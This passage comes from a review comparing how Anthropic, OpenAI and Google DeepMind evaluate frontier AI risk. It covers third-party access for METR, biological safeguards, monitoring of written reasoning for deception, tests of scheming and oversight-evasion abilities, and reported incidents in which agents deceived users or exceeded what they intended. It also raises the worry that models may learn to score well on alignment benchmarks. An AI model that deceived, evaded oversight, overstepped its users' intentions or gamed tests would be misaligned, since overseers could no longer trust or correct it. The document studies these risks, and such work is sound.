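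Better access could make future reviews more informative. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced by Anthropic on 15 October, that gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as the company's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of this kind of access, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can now be more confident that METR saw the relevant facts before reaching its conclusion, but they still cannot apply the removal test themselves.

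### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes more white-box work with its models than its main rivals do, so its practice on interpretability is a poor guide to the whole industry. Its practice on robustness is more representative. Within about three months in 2025, each of the three companies added protections to a model because it could no longer confidently say that the model was too weak to help with biological weapons.

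| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Early case of extra biological safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
| Notable evidence about hidden aims | Tests of behaviour, limited covert ability, white-box analysis | Tests of behaviour, monitoring of written reasoning | Tests of the abilities that scheming would require |

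Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches the threshold called High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. Staff prepare one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards before the launch and OpenAI fixed weaknesses the institute found, so jailbreak resistance was a condition of release here too.

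OpenAI has relied more on a model's written reasoning than on its activations to detect deception. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a monitor to read this reasoning in conversations resembling ordinary traffic, and reported a deception rate of 2.1 per cent, down from 4.8 per cent for its earlier model o3. This method needs no theory of what happens inside the network, but it depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters.

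OpenAI has also worked on making tests more realistic, using a different approach from Anthropic's. In June 2026 it described a way to predict a new model's behaviour by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and the method could not detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. The method is useful for common faults, but a service that handled a billion messages a day could produce 5,000 instances a day of a behaviour just at that limit, and a single instance might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

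Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse and for models that might undermine human control. Before deploying a model that reaches a level for misuse, the company must make a case that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For the risk that a model has hidden aims, the company has explicitly developed the argument that a model is safe if it lacks the ability to do serious harm. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company designed five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They reasoned that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming, and no model they tested showed a worrying level of these abilities.

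In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues reported that their research had helped Google deploy probes that detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Google and Anthropic therefore both now run a simple interpretability tool on real traffic to make their models more robust against misuse. This is stronger evidence that they rely on interpretability than either company's attempts to find a hidden goal in a model.

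It is difficult to compare the companies more closely because they do not publish the same information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. All four companies took part, but METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR (2026) classified known incidents by how deceptive the agents had been and how far they had knowingly exceeded what their users intended. It concluded that assessing a whole company periodically looked more promising than judging each model at release, partly because a company may use a model heavily before the model has a system card.

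Misalignment incidents have had more visible effects than any of the four programmes' findings on misalignment. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down the reinforcement learning of their models after a series of such incidents. She also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on them. The companies had less reason to doubt the incidents than a test result, because agents had done something alarming in practice.

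The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is also becoming harder to make outside Anthropic. In August 2025 METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, replicating itself or sabotaging its developer, largely because it could reliably complete only short software tasks. The longest tasks it could complete half the time would take a skilled person about two hours and seventeen minutes. METR tried to make the same measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not produce one.
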